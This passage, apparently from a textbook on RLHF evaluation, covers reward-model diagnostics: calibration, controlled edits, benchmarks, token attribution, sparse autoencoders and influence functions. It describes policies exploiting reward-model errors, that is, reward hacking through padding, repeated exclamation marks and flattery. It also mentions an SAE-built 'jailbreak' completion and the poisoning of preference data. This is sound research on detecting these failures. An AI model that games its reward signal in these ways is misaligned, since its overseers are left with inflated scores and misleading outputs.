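The table in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists seven metrics, including win rates, KL and safety violations, but omits refusals of harmless requests, variety and cost. The set below adds these three, with sizes that suit the example study.

| Measure | How to run it |
|---|---|
| Held-out reward | Score the 1,000 test answers with a reward model built from other pairs and another base model |
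| Correct answers | At least 1,000 checkable problems, with one attempt and with 16 |
| Safety | 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones that look dangerous |
| Variety | 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, at the temperature users will get |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 500 prompts from a source that no arm trained on, with the win rate reported separately |
| Earlier skills | The SFT model's benchmarks, repeated after training and reported one by one |
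| Cost | Training compute, plus tokens and model passes per answer |

A method that wins on quality can still be the worse choice if it needs much more compute per answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, three rounds of iterative DPO nearly doubled the average answer length, which roughly doubles the compute needed to generate each answer. Best-of-16 needs 32 passes per answer, 16 to write and 16 to score, while a PPO model needs one. In the example study, PPO takes 720,000 more passes to train than best-of-16, so it uses fewer passes in total after about 23,000 answers, not counting those used for tuning.

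With this many measures, some arm will usually win on one and lose on another, and researchers who see the results first may emphasize the favourable ones. Before training, they should therefore name one main measure and set a limit on the acceptable loss for each of the others. An arm counts as better overall only if it wins on the main measure and the 90% interval for the difference on every other measure stays within that measure's limit. Otherwise, researchers should name no overall winner and should report the gain and the loss in the same sentence, including in the abstract.

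Suppose PPO beats DPO on fresh samples with a significant win rate of 58%, but refuses 9% of the harmless requests while DPO refuses 4%. With 300 prompts, the interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 8 points. If the limit on extra refusals was 5 points, the interval extends past it, so the researchers can't conclude that PPO is better overall. They can still test earlier PPO checkpoints on the validation prompts. If one of them refuses about as rarely as DPO and keeps most of the lead in win rate, the problem was the choice of checkpoint, and new runs stopped at that point can test whether PPO wins without the extra refusals.

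## Testing a reward model on single examples

PPO and best-of-n both search for responses that score highly, so they expose a reward model's errors far more often than a random set of test pairs would. A reward model that ranks 95% of held-out pairs correctly can still ruin a policy if the other 5% share a pattern that the policy can learn to produce. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), a study of models that handle images, reports that two of four GRPO configurations failed in this way. One policy answered every input with repeated exclamation marks, and another's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.

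Accuracy on held-out pairs can miss such an error. Shen and colleagues point out that a shortcut such as length can give nearly perfect test accuracy if the test data have the same bias as the training data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that RLHF applies the reward model only to the policy's own responses, which may differ a lot from those in the test pairs. A study that includes PPO, or uses a reward model as its judge, therefore needs someone to look at individual scores.

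### Ranking the errors

The first step is to score preference pairs that the reward model didn't train on. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and the logistic function σ turns it into the model's probability that the chosen response is better. Scores of 2.1 and 0.4 give a margin of 1.7 and a probability of σ(1.7) ≈ 85%. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be about 15%.

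The next step is to sort the pairs by margin and read the most negative ones first. A mistake with a margin near zero may be noise, but one with a large negative margin can do serious damage in training, because the odds of the worse response over the better one at the RLHF optimum grow exponentially with the gap in scores.

For each pair where the reward model disagrees with the label, the reader decides whether the label is wrong, the reward model is wrong, or the two responses are about equally good. It helps to judge the responses before looking at the label or the scores.

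Even a perfectly calibrated reward model makes some confident mistakes. If it ranks 200 pairs with 95% confidence, about ten of the rankings should be wrong. A pattern in the mistakes is therefore evidence of a bias only if it's less common among correctly ranked pairs with similar margins. Reading 50 mistakes and 50 of these correctly ranked pairs is a reasonable start.

### Checking calibration

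A reward model is calibrated if the pairs to which it gives 85% come out right about 85% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses the standard measure, expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by probability and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 400 pairs have an average probability of 60% and 58% are right, 350 have 75% and 68% are right, and 250 have 92% and 80% are right. The error is 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 12 = 6.3 percentage points. Most of it comes from the larger margins, where the model is overconfident.

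*WildReward* (2026) first converts margins to probabilities with σ(a × margin + b), fitting a and b on half the pairs and measuring calibration on the other half. The fit needs the absolute size of the margin as its input and whether the model ranked the pair correctly as its label. With chosen-minus-rejected margins, every example would have the same label, leaving nothing to fit. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, the margins are twice as large as they should be. Halving all the scores fixes that but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't remove a bias.

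Good calibration on average can also hide opposite errors in two groups. *Calibrated Preference Learning* gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of weather. If it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, the forecasts look calibrated when pooled but are wrong for both. For a reward model, it's worth checking calibration separately for pairs where it favours the longer response and pairs where it favours the shorter one.

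The same paper found that well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate, but the link was weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The paper suggests that confidence predicts correctness less well in these tasks because a small slip can make the whole answer wrong.

### Disagreements about the policies' own answers

The next step is to score the trained policies' answers to the validation prompts and pick out those where the reward model scores one arm's answer higher and the judge prefers the other's. If PPO has exploited an error in the reward model, the effects should be concentrated on these prompts.

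A person should read these cases, because the judge may be wrong and may share the reward model's bias toward long answers. The same person should also read a random sample of prompts on which the judge and the reward model agree. If PPO's answer is longer in 80% of the disagreements, that means little if it is also longer in 80% of the agreements.

A reward model's scores can disagree with a gold reward model's even without any policy training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The standard Bradley-Terry model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold reward model rated the Bradley-Terry picks lowest.

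### Changing one property at a time

Reading can suggest a cause, and a controlled edit can test it. The researcher changes one property of a response, keeps everything else the same, and records the change in score. Four edits cover many common problems:

- pad the answer without adding information
- make it more polite or flattering
- replace one correct fact with a false one
- remove headings, bold type and bullet points

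The sizes of these effects matter as well as their signs. If padding raises the score by 0.8 and a false date lowers it by only 0.3, a padded wrong answer will outscore a short correct one.

The cleanest edits add a fixed phrase to a response. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers and tested five reward models, including some of the best open ones. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the direct one over the hedged one, so training a policy on their scores would teach it to sound certain.

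Another test put a wrong answer in the user's message, using only questions whose answers the reward model otherwise ranked correctly. The five models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. One of the newer models did so 58% of the time, although it almost always favored the user's answer when it was correct. It would have seemed the best of the five if the user had been right in every test case.

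A change in score isn't necessarily a bias, because people may like the change too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore had three people judge each of 100 edited pairs for each of five properties. The models tested favoured list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on over 50% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

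### Why rewriting once isn't enough

Most properties need a language model to rewrite the text, and it rarely changes only what it was asked to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how badly this can distort the result. They took film reviews, added typos to those that began with a vowel, and measured the effect of starting with a vowel on a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. GPT-4o did the rewriting, and it fixed the typos without being asked. One review scored as follows:

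| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The original scores 2.0 lower than the first rewrite because of its typos, not because it starts with a vowel. RATE compares the two rewrites instead. GPT-4o has fixed the typos in both, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. If a response initially lacks the property, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, and the effect is still the score with the property minus the score without it. Averaging these differences over many responses gives the effect of the property.

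The simplest method compares the average scores of existing responses with and without the property. In this test, it did no better than a single rewrite. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimates from both methods moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The proof that RATE works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the property. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop some when it shortens one. Experimenters should read a sample of the rewrites to check that only the length has changed.

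On real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison, since longer answers often differ in other ways too. RATE tests only whether length itself raises the score. PPO responds to the whole score, so a policy may still learn to write longer answers even if the reward comes from the extra information in them.

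Fein and colleagues found that the direction of length bias varies. An older reward model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized them. Sometimes the newer models ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. However, an 8-billion-parameter model had expanded the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, and the researchers didn't rewrite them back to their original length. Any errors or awkward phrasing the 8-billion-parameter model introduced would therefore count as an effect of length.

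### Edits that flip a preference

RATE gives an average over many responses. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, try to explain one comparison at a time. Their method takes a pair that the reward model has ranked and works through 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness and verbosity:

1. GPT-4o finds the words in both responses that bear on the attribute.
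2. It rewrites the higher-scoring response to be worse in that respect, changing mainly those words, and separately rewrites the lower-scoring one to be better.
3. The reward model scores each new version against the other original response.

If editing an attribute of a response flips the reward model's preference, the edit is a counterfactual, and the attribute probably mattered to the ranking. An edit that leaves the preference unchanged is a semifactual, and the attribute probably mattered less. The share of pairs that flip when an attribute is edited shows how sensitive the reward model is to it overall.

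In one example from Jiang and colleagues, about a phone number, two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both favoured a response that declined to reveal private information over one that tried to identify the owner. Five different edits to the refusal, including making it less assertive, reversed the first model's preference, while only edits that made it less sensitive or less informative reversed the second's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference was better justified. In another pair, about betting on dog fights, making the refusal disrespectful to the user raised its score. They found a similar preference for disrespectful versions in two 8-billion-parameter reward models.

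The method doesn't always find an edit that flips the preference. It found flips from both sides for 80% of pairs in a helpfulness dataset but for only 33% in HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer. Flips also depend on the original margin. Lowering the preferred response's score by 0.5 flips a pair with a margin of 0.3, but lowering it by 2 doesn't flip a pair with a margin of 3. Researchers should therefore report the change in score beside each flip. Because the method rewrites only once, they should confirm any surprising result by rewriting twice. Methods that trace a score to individual tokens can then narrow the cause.

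### Test sets of hard pairs

Public test sets let researchers compare a reward model with others before training against it. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher on chat, reasoning and safety prompts. It soon became much less useful for choosing between strong models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after RLHF.

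*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench because it uses mostly new prompts from real users and, in most domains, compares one correct response with three wrong ones. Random guessing scores 25% in those domains, and strong models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The last column gives results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the paper's highest average, 84.1.

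| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must do | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Detect false statements | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Check a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Pick the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Tell when to comply and when to refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Reject off-topic answers | 98.4 |
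| Ties | 102 | Treat equally correct answers alike | 81.2 |

The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Otherwise, training could push a policy to always say "green".

RM-Bench, another test set, varies the style of the responses. In its easy pairs, the better response also has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs, the worse response does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for many models, including these three:

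| Pairs | Skywork v0.2, built on Gemma 2 27B | Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 8B | Skywork V2 (40M version), built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9 | 91.9 | 97.6 |
| Normal | 71.9 | 85.7 | 96.9 |
| Hard | 42.1 | 70.1 | 93.5 |
| Average | 67.6 | 82.6 | 96.0 |

The Gemma-based model does worse than guessing on hard pairs despite a respectable average, so style often outweighs correctness in its scores. The paper also reports that retraining a similar model to reduce this bias raised its hard score by 10.2 points but lowered its easy score by 5.6, so the average rose by only 1.7.

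### Do test scores predict training results?

A reward model's test score is a good guide to its performance in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses on seven benchmarks, and the models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Test scores were a less reliable guide to PPO results. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with 17 reward models and kept the best checkpoint for each. The SFT model scored 54.1 before training, and a DPO model trained on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3.

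| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weak ones from the policy's model family | 6–42 | 21–50 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Nine decent ones from that family | 50–69 | 48–54 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from that family, trained on other prompts | 66–67 | 49–50 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 55–56 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine decent reward models had test scores spanning 19 points, but the policies trained with them using PPO performed almost equally well. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest test scores and best-of-16 results, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. A good best-of-n result therefore doesn't guarantee that a downloaded reward model will work for PPO.

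Malik and colleagues attribute this gap to the mismatch between the reward model and the policy it trains. Differences in the scale of reward models' scores could also explain it, because the same KL coefficient can impose a much stronger penalty with one reward model than with another. The researchers repeated the runs with one lower coefficient and the gap remained, which makes scale a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model. The example study already trains its own reward model, which should start from the shared SFT checkpoint.

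Other studies also find that test scores predict PPO results poorly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, and that accuracy was more closely related to best-of-n results than to PPO results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports an NDCG (a ranking measure) of 0.93 for predicting PPO results. But NDCG can be high even when the relationship is weak. The benchmark's rank correlation with PPO results was only 0.37, and two other benchmarks had NDCGs of about 0.7 with rank correlations of 0.14 or less.

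A reward model used as the test judge also needs a check for bias toward its own base model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, so an arm trained on data from the judge's base model may score too high.

### From raw scores to a length bias

The numbers in this example are invented. The example study's reward model ranks 74% of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly. One prompt is about how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk.

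| Response | Words | Human label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Ten to twelve minutes, then cool it in cold water." | 10 | Chosen | 0.9 |
| B: the same advice, repeated under three headings | 120 | Rejected | 3.1 |

The margin is −2.2, so the reward model gives A only a 10% chance of being better. This pair is among the 50 most confident mistakes. In 41 of them, the reward model favoured the longer response, compared with 32 of 50 correctly ranked pairs with similar margins. Splitting all the held-out pairs by length points the same way:

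| Human choice | Pairs | Reward model correct |
|---|---|---|
| The longer response | 550 | 86% |
| The shorter response | 450 | 59% |

People chose the longer response 55% of the time, and the reward model did so 66% of the time. The model's calibration looks fine overall, since it correctly ranked 169 (84.5%) of 200 pairs with an average predicted probability of 85%. But its accuracy was 80% on the 140 pairs where it favoured the longer response and 95% on the other 60.

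These patterns could still have another cause, such as better formatting in long answers, so the team runs a controlled edit. A language model pads answer A without adding information, which raises its score from 0.9 to 2.0. The model then cuts the padded version back to A's original length, which lowers the score to 1.2. Of the initial 1.1 increase, 0.3 therefore comes from other changes the model made while rewriting, and the corrected effect of padding is 0.8.

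Over 200 responses, the corrected effect averages 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 0.8. Padding alone would therefore turn an even comparison into a 67% preference for the padded version. When people compare 100 of these pairs, they choose the padded version only 30 times, so the reward model has a length bias. In the egg example, padding explains about 0.8 of the 2.2-point gap, and B's headings are the next thing to test.

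The team then checks whether PPO has exploited the bias. On the validation prompts, PPO's answers average 410 tokens, compared with 290 for DPO on fresh samples. PPO's answer is longer on 90% of the prompts where the reward model favours PPO and the judge favours DPO, and on 65% of the prompts where the reward model and the judge agree. A person reads 50 of the disagreements and finds that most of the extra text is repetition.

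To repair the reward model, the team can add training pairs in which the rejected response is a padded copy of the chosen one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) improved three reward models on two tests of bias with a similar method, in which GPT-4o added a suspected bias to the rejected response while keeping its substance. The team then repeats the padding test on new responses, because the correction can make the model penalize useful detail. If the effect of padding is now close to zero and accuracy on held-out pairs hasn't fallen, the team reruns best-of-16, PPO and DPO on fresh samples, since all three arms used the biased scores.

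## Tracing a reward score to words, features and training data

In the boiled-egg example, the reward model scored the longer answer 2.2 points higher, and padding accounted for about 0.8 of those points. To explain the rest, researchers can look at the words of the response, the features the reward model computes from them, or the preference pairs it was trained on. These methods nearly always produce a plausible explanation, so researchers should test it with an edit before acting on it.

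### Removing words

The simplest method deletes part of the response and records how much the score falls. Suppose the team scores four versions of the egg answer (the numbers are invented):

| | Without repetition | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Without headings | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| With headings | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Deleting only the headings from the full answer lowers the score by 1.4, and deleting only the repetition lowers it by 1.6. These drops add up to 3.0, more than the whole gap of 2.2, because each feature matters more when the other is present. Deletion can also miss a cause. If an answer apologizes twice and one apology is enough to raise the score, deleting either one alone doesn't change the score.

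SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. The headings add 0.6 to the plain answer and 1.4 to the repetitive one, for an average of 1.0. The repetition adds 0.8 without the headings and 1.6 with them, for an average of 1.2, so the two averages now sum to 2.2. *More Than Words* (2021) explains that SHAP's attributions and the score of an empty input always add up to the full score. Checking this sum is useful for catching bugs, but splitting the score equally among all the words would also pass the check.

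Twenty sentences have over a million possible subsets, so in practice SHAP uses only a sample of them. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) describes SHAP and a related method, LIME, as fitting a linear model to the scores of altered inputs. Each word's coefficient is its attribution, and the methods differ in how they weight the samples. The results are noisy, so it's worth repeating the calculation with new random masks. Masking also creates broken sentences unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which alone may lower the score.

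### Using gradients

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in score when a "null" token replaces it. Measuring this exactly takes one extra pass per token. They approximate it for all tokens at once, with a single forward and backward pass:

influence of token i ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e_null)

Here eᵢ is the reward model's vector for the token, and ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to that vector. The approximation is poor when the score doesn't change linearly between the two tokens. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

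The choice of null token matters a lot. Wu and colleagues used their attributions to divide the reward for each reasoning step among its tokens, then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO.

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all token vectors | 52.5% |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| No attribution: every token gets its step's reward | 50.6% |

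Attribution brought no benefit with the end-of-turn token. Wu and colleagues suggest that this token signals a finished response, so inserting it adds information instead of removing it. They also found that using only the size of each attribution worked better than using both size and sign (53.8% against 52.6%). They suspect an imbalance between positive and negative attributions, but the signs may also be unreliable, which would be a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a word raised or lowered the score.

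Better training results are only indirect evidence that an attribution is correct. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that dividing a reward among tokens with methods such as SHAP leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The same is true of any division with the same total, including a random one. In the paper's PPO experiments, SHAP raised the win rate against the SFT model from 48.7% to 54.0% on one dataset and lowered it from 57.6% to 53.8% on another.

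### Scoring each prefix

A reward model can output a number after every token, but standard training applies the loss only to the number at the final token and discards the rest, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may assign arbitrary scores to partial responses. A sudden drop in the score at one word might therefore mark an error or just an unfinished sentence.

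*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes training the reward model so that a prefix's score equals the score of its best possible completion. "The capital of Australia is" would then keep a high score, and adding "Sydney" would lower it. With an ordinary reward model, a researcher can instead have the policy write 16 completions of a prefix and average their full scores. Since each prefix needs its own completions, scoring at the end of each sentence is more practical than scoring after every token.

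### DPO's reward for each token

A DPO-trained policy provides token scores without any masking. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too:

r(x,y) = Σₜ β log [ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

If β is 0.1 and the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 where the reference gives 0.01, that token contributes −0.23.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q\** that, for an optimal policy, a token's implicit reward equals its immediate reward plus the change in the value the policy can expect from the rest of the response, after the KL penalty. When the only reward comes at the end, a token's implicit reward is therefore the change in the response's expected value, which is what people hope to learn from prefix scores.

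Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. They edited a correct summary so that it gave the offer as 250k and the job as a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the tokens containing the two errors, although the training labels had only compared whole summaries. They describe this evidence as qualitative and don't report how often the method finds a planted error.

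The method fails in some predictable ways. The log-ratio measures what preference training changed, so an error that was equally unlikely before and after DPO gets a score near zero. Scores are also negative on average for responses sampled from the reference model, where the mean implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), or −1.2 if β is 0.1 and the KL is 12 nats. A negative score therefore doesn't by itself mark a bad token, and it is more useful to compare the score with the one at the same position in a corrected response.

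The most important tokens can also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranks tokens by the size of their implicit reward and reports that the top 20% have limited overlap between checkpoints. An explanation that appears at only one checkpoint is therefore weak.

### Comparing implicit and explicit rewards

Researchers can compare implicit and explicit rewards by their margins on the same pair of answers, but not by their raw scores. For the egg question, the explicit reward model's margin for the short answer is −2.2. Suppose DPO with β = 0.1 has lowered the log-probability of the short answer by 4 and of the long one by 9, relative to the reference model. The implicit rewards are then −0.4 and −0.9, a margin of +0.5 for the short answer. These margins correspond to a 10% chance that the short answer is better under the explicit model and a 62% chance under the implicit reward.

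The team can calibrate both sets of margins on the 1,000 held-out pairs and read the pairs where the margins differ most. If the explicit model favours the longer answer in most of these, its length bias probably comes from the model itself and not only from the shared data.

To compare explanations as well as margins, the team should make the same edit to the response in both cases and recompute the total score. A token's log-ratio depends only on that token and the text before it, whereas masking a word in the explicit model measures the word's effect within the whole response. If a response states a wrong figure and corrects it two sentences later, the explicit model may barely penalize the error, but the log-ratio at the wrong figure cannot reflect the correction.

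### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for odd scores rather than starting with one. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens each, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One, built on Gemma 2 2B, put "LOVE" first and had slurs and words for violence near the bottom. The other, built on Llama 3.2 3B, put "freedom" first and had mostly fragments of code at the bottom. Across all ten models, those with the same base model gave more similar rankings, even after accounting for their RewardBench rankings.

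Christian and colleagues also compared the models with votes from a website where visitors rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two models agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs of items, and a model and the human ranking agreed on about 65%. "Black people" ranked around 200th in the human votes and around 6,600th on average in the models. As an explanation, the researchers suggest that identity terms appear disproportionately in rejected responses in safety data. However, the website's visitors aren't a representative sample.

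Some answers, such as "depends", scored well as both the greatest and the worst thing ever, so changing "greatest" to "worst" in the question didn't simply reverse the ranking. Common words also tended to score higher. After controlling for how positive or negative the words were, this held in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question but only two for the "greatest" question.

For longer answers, the researchers used a gradient-guided search. In the Gemma-based model, "LIFE." preceded by the asterisks used for bold type scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. The test takes little enough compute to run on any new reward model, but one-word answers are very different from a policy's usual output. A high-scoring word may point to a bias, but confirming it requires testing the word in ordinary responses.

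### Features and named sub-scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers use it on a reward model in four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the reward model's activations.
2. Find features that are more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or that change the score.
3. Read the texts that activate each feature most and give the feature a name, usually with a language model's help.
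4. Change the feature, or the text that activates it, and score the response again.

Many studies are strongest on the first three steps. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to name its features, and one feature associated with human preferences covered privacy, respect and responsible communication. In *SparseRM* (2025), only four of the top ten features for truthfulness were directly about whether a statement is correct, and another responded to jokes and pranks. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) explicitly makes no claim that its features cause reasoning.

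Other papers use features to intervene. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* presents a "jailbreak" completion written by hand using features that affected a 7-billion-parameter model's reward. *SAFER* (2025) uses safety features to poison or clean preference data.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) altered the data for 5% of prompts to teach Llama 3.1 8B a trait such as overconfidence, then trained again with measures to suppress it. One measure subtracted a score for the trait from the reward. Most of the measures substantially reduced the trait, although removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole response. The researchers had found each trait's direction using separate examples made for that purpose, so the experiment does not show that they would have discovered an unknown trait.

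Named sub-scores avoid the need to interpret features. One set of weights for the HelpSteer2 dataset calculates a response's score as

1.04 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

If two responses differ only by 2 points of verbosity, the more verbose one scores 0.66 lower, and verbosity explains the whole difference. But when a model predicts the sub-scores, they may not measure what their names suggest. If padding an answer raises its "correctness", the length bias has only moved into that sub-score.

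### The training pairs behind a score

Influence functions estimate how a result would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. For a training pair d, the influence is

I(d) = −∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on the training pair, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a validation set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With a single parameter, H = 2, ∇L = 0.4 and ∇ℓ = −0.5, the influence is +0.1, so giving this pair more weight would raise the validation loss. Replacing L with the margin of one pair identifies the training examples that pushed that margin up or down.

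For a language model, H is far too large to invert, so Min and colleagues approximate its inverse and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 pairs takes about 11 hours, and each new question then takes about 90 seconds.

They tested the method by planting biases in a set of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one version, they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another, 4.2% to favour flattering ones. When the validation set contained good, concise answers, a flipped pair had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time. For flattery, the figure was 71%. Other outlier-detection methods reached about 60%, where chance is 50%.

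The method also found errors in the original labels. People judged 47 of the 100 most harmful pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. But they judged 38 of the flagged pairs to be correct, so deleting everything the method flags would discard good data. The 80% figure fell to 62% when the validation set came from a different dataset.

### What a preference dataset rewards

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the preferences in a whole dataset instead of tracing one score. The method subtracts the text embedding of one response in each pair from that of the other and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair. A language model names each feature from five examples, and a second one checks the name on up to 300 new pairs. A regression then estimates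 how each feature affects a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

On average, these features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labels. They also revealed conflicts between datasets. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, which helps explain why training on such votes reduced safety so much in Ivison and colleagues' experiments.

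To test this finding, Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Random guessing would score 25%, so the flips did more than cancel the old preference.

The features are still only correlated with preferences. In another dataset, responses that mentioned sustainability had win rates 34 points lower, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. The method also excludes questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings probably don't capture correctness. A related method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), compresses a dataset into a short list of written principles. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly a dataset rewards traits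 described in words, and found a preference for politeness in two datasets but almost none in general arena data.

### Testing an explanation with an edit

The test should use a different edit from the one that produced the explanation, because repeating the same edit adds no new evidence. If masking suggested that headings raise the score, rewriting headings as ordinary sentences in other responses would test that claim.

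| Explanation | Edit to try | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to words | Reword the top-ranked phrase and a random phrase of equal length | Indirect: mixed results as a training signal |
| DPO's token rewards | Insert an error, and separately a correct but unusual word | Found both errors in the salary summary; no success rate |
| One-word scores | Add high-scoring words to ordinary answers | Similar patterns in longer strings found by search |
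| Internal features | Rewrite the text to remove one feature, or suppress it in the model | Suppressing planted traits worked |
| Influence of training pairs | Relabel or remove the top-ranked pairs and retrain | Found planted biases and real labelling errors |
| Dataset descriptions | Flip the labels on pairs with one feature and retrain | Passed for refusals in Arena data |

Retraining tests need a control. Suppose influence functions trace the egg error to 400 of the 20,000 training pairs, mostly ones in which a long answer with headings beat a short one. The team retrains the reward model without those pairs, and again without 400 random pairs, using three seeds each time. If the margin in favour of the long answer falls from 2.2 to about 0.9 without the flagged pairs but stays near 2.2 without the random ones, the flagged pairs probably caused much of the error. Since the team used the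 egg question to select the flagged pairs, it should also repeat the padding test on the other 200 responses, where the average effect was 0.7.

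## A published comparison checked step by step

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, propose a small change to PPO and compare the modified version with SFT, DPO and ordinary PPO. They report that it beats PPO by about 20 percentage points in human evaluations. The models are old, but the design is typical of papers that introduce a training method, and the tables are detailed enough to check most of the claims.

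### The method

Before PPO starts, the SFT model writes k responses to each training prompt, and the reward model scores them. During PPO, each new response earns its own score minus the average of those k scores:

contrastive reward = r(x,y) − (1/k) Σⱼ r(x,yⱼ)

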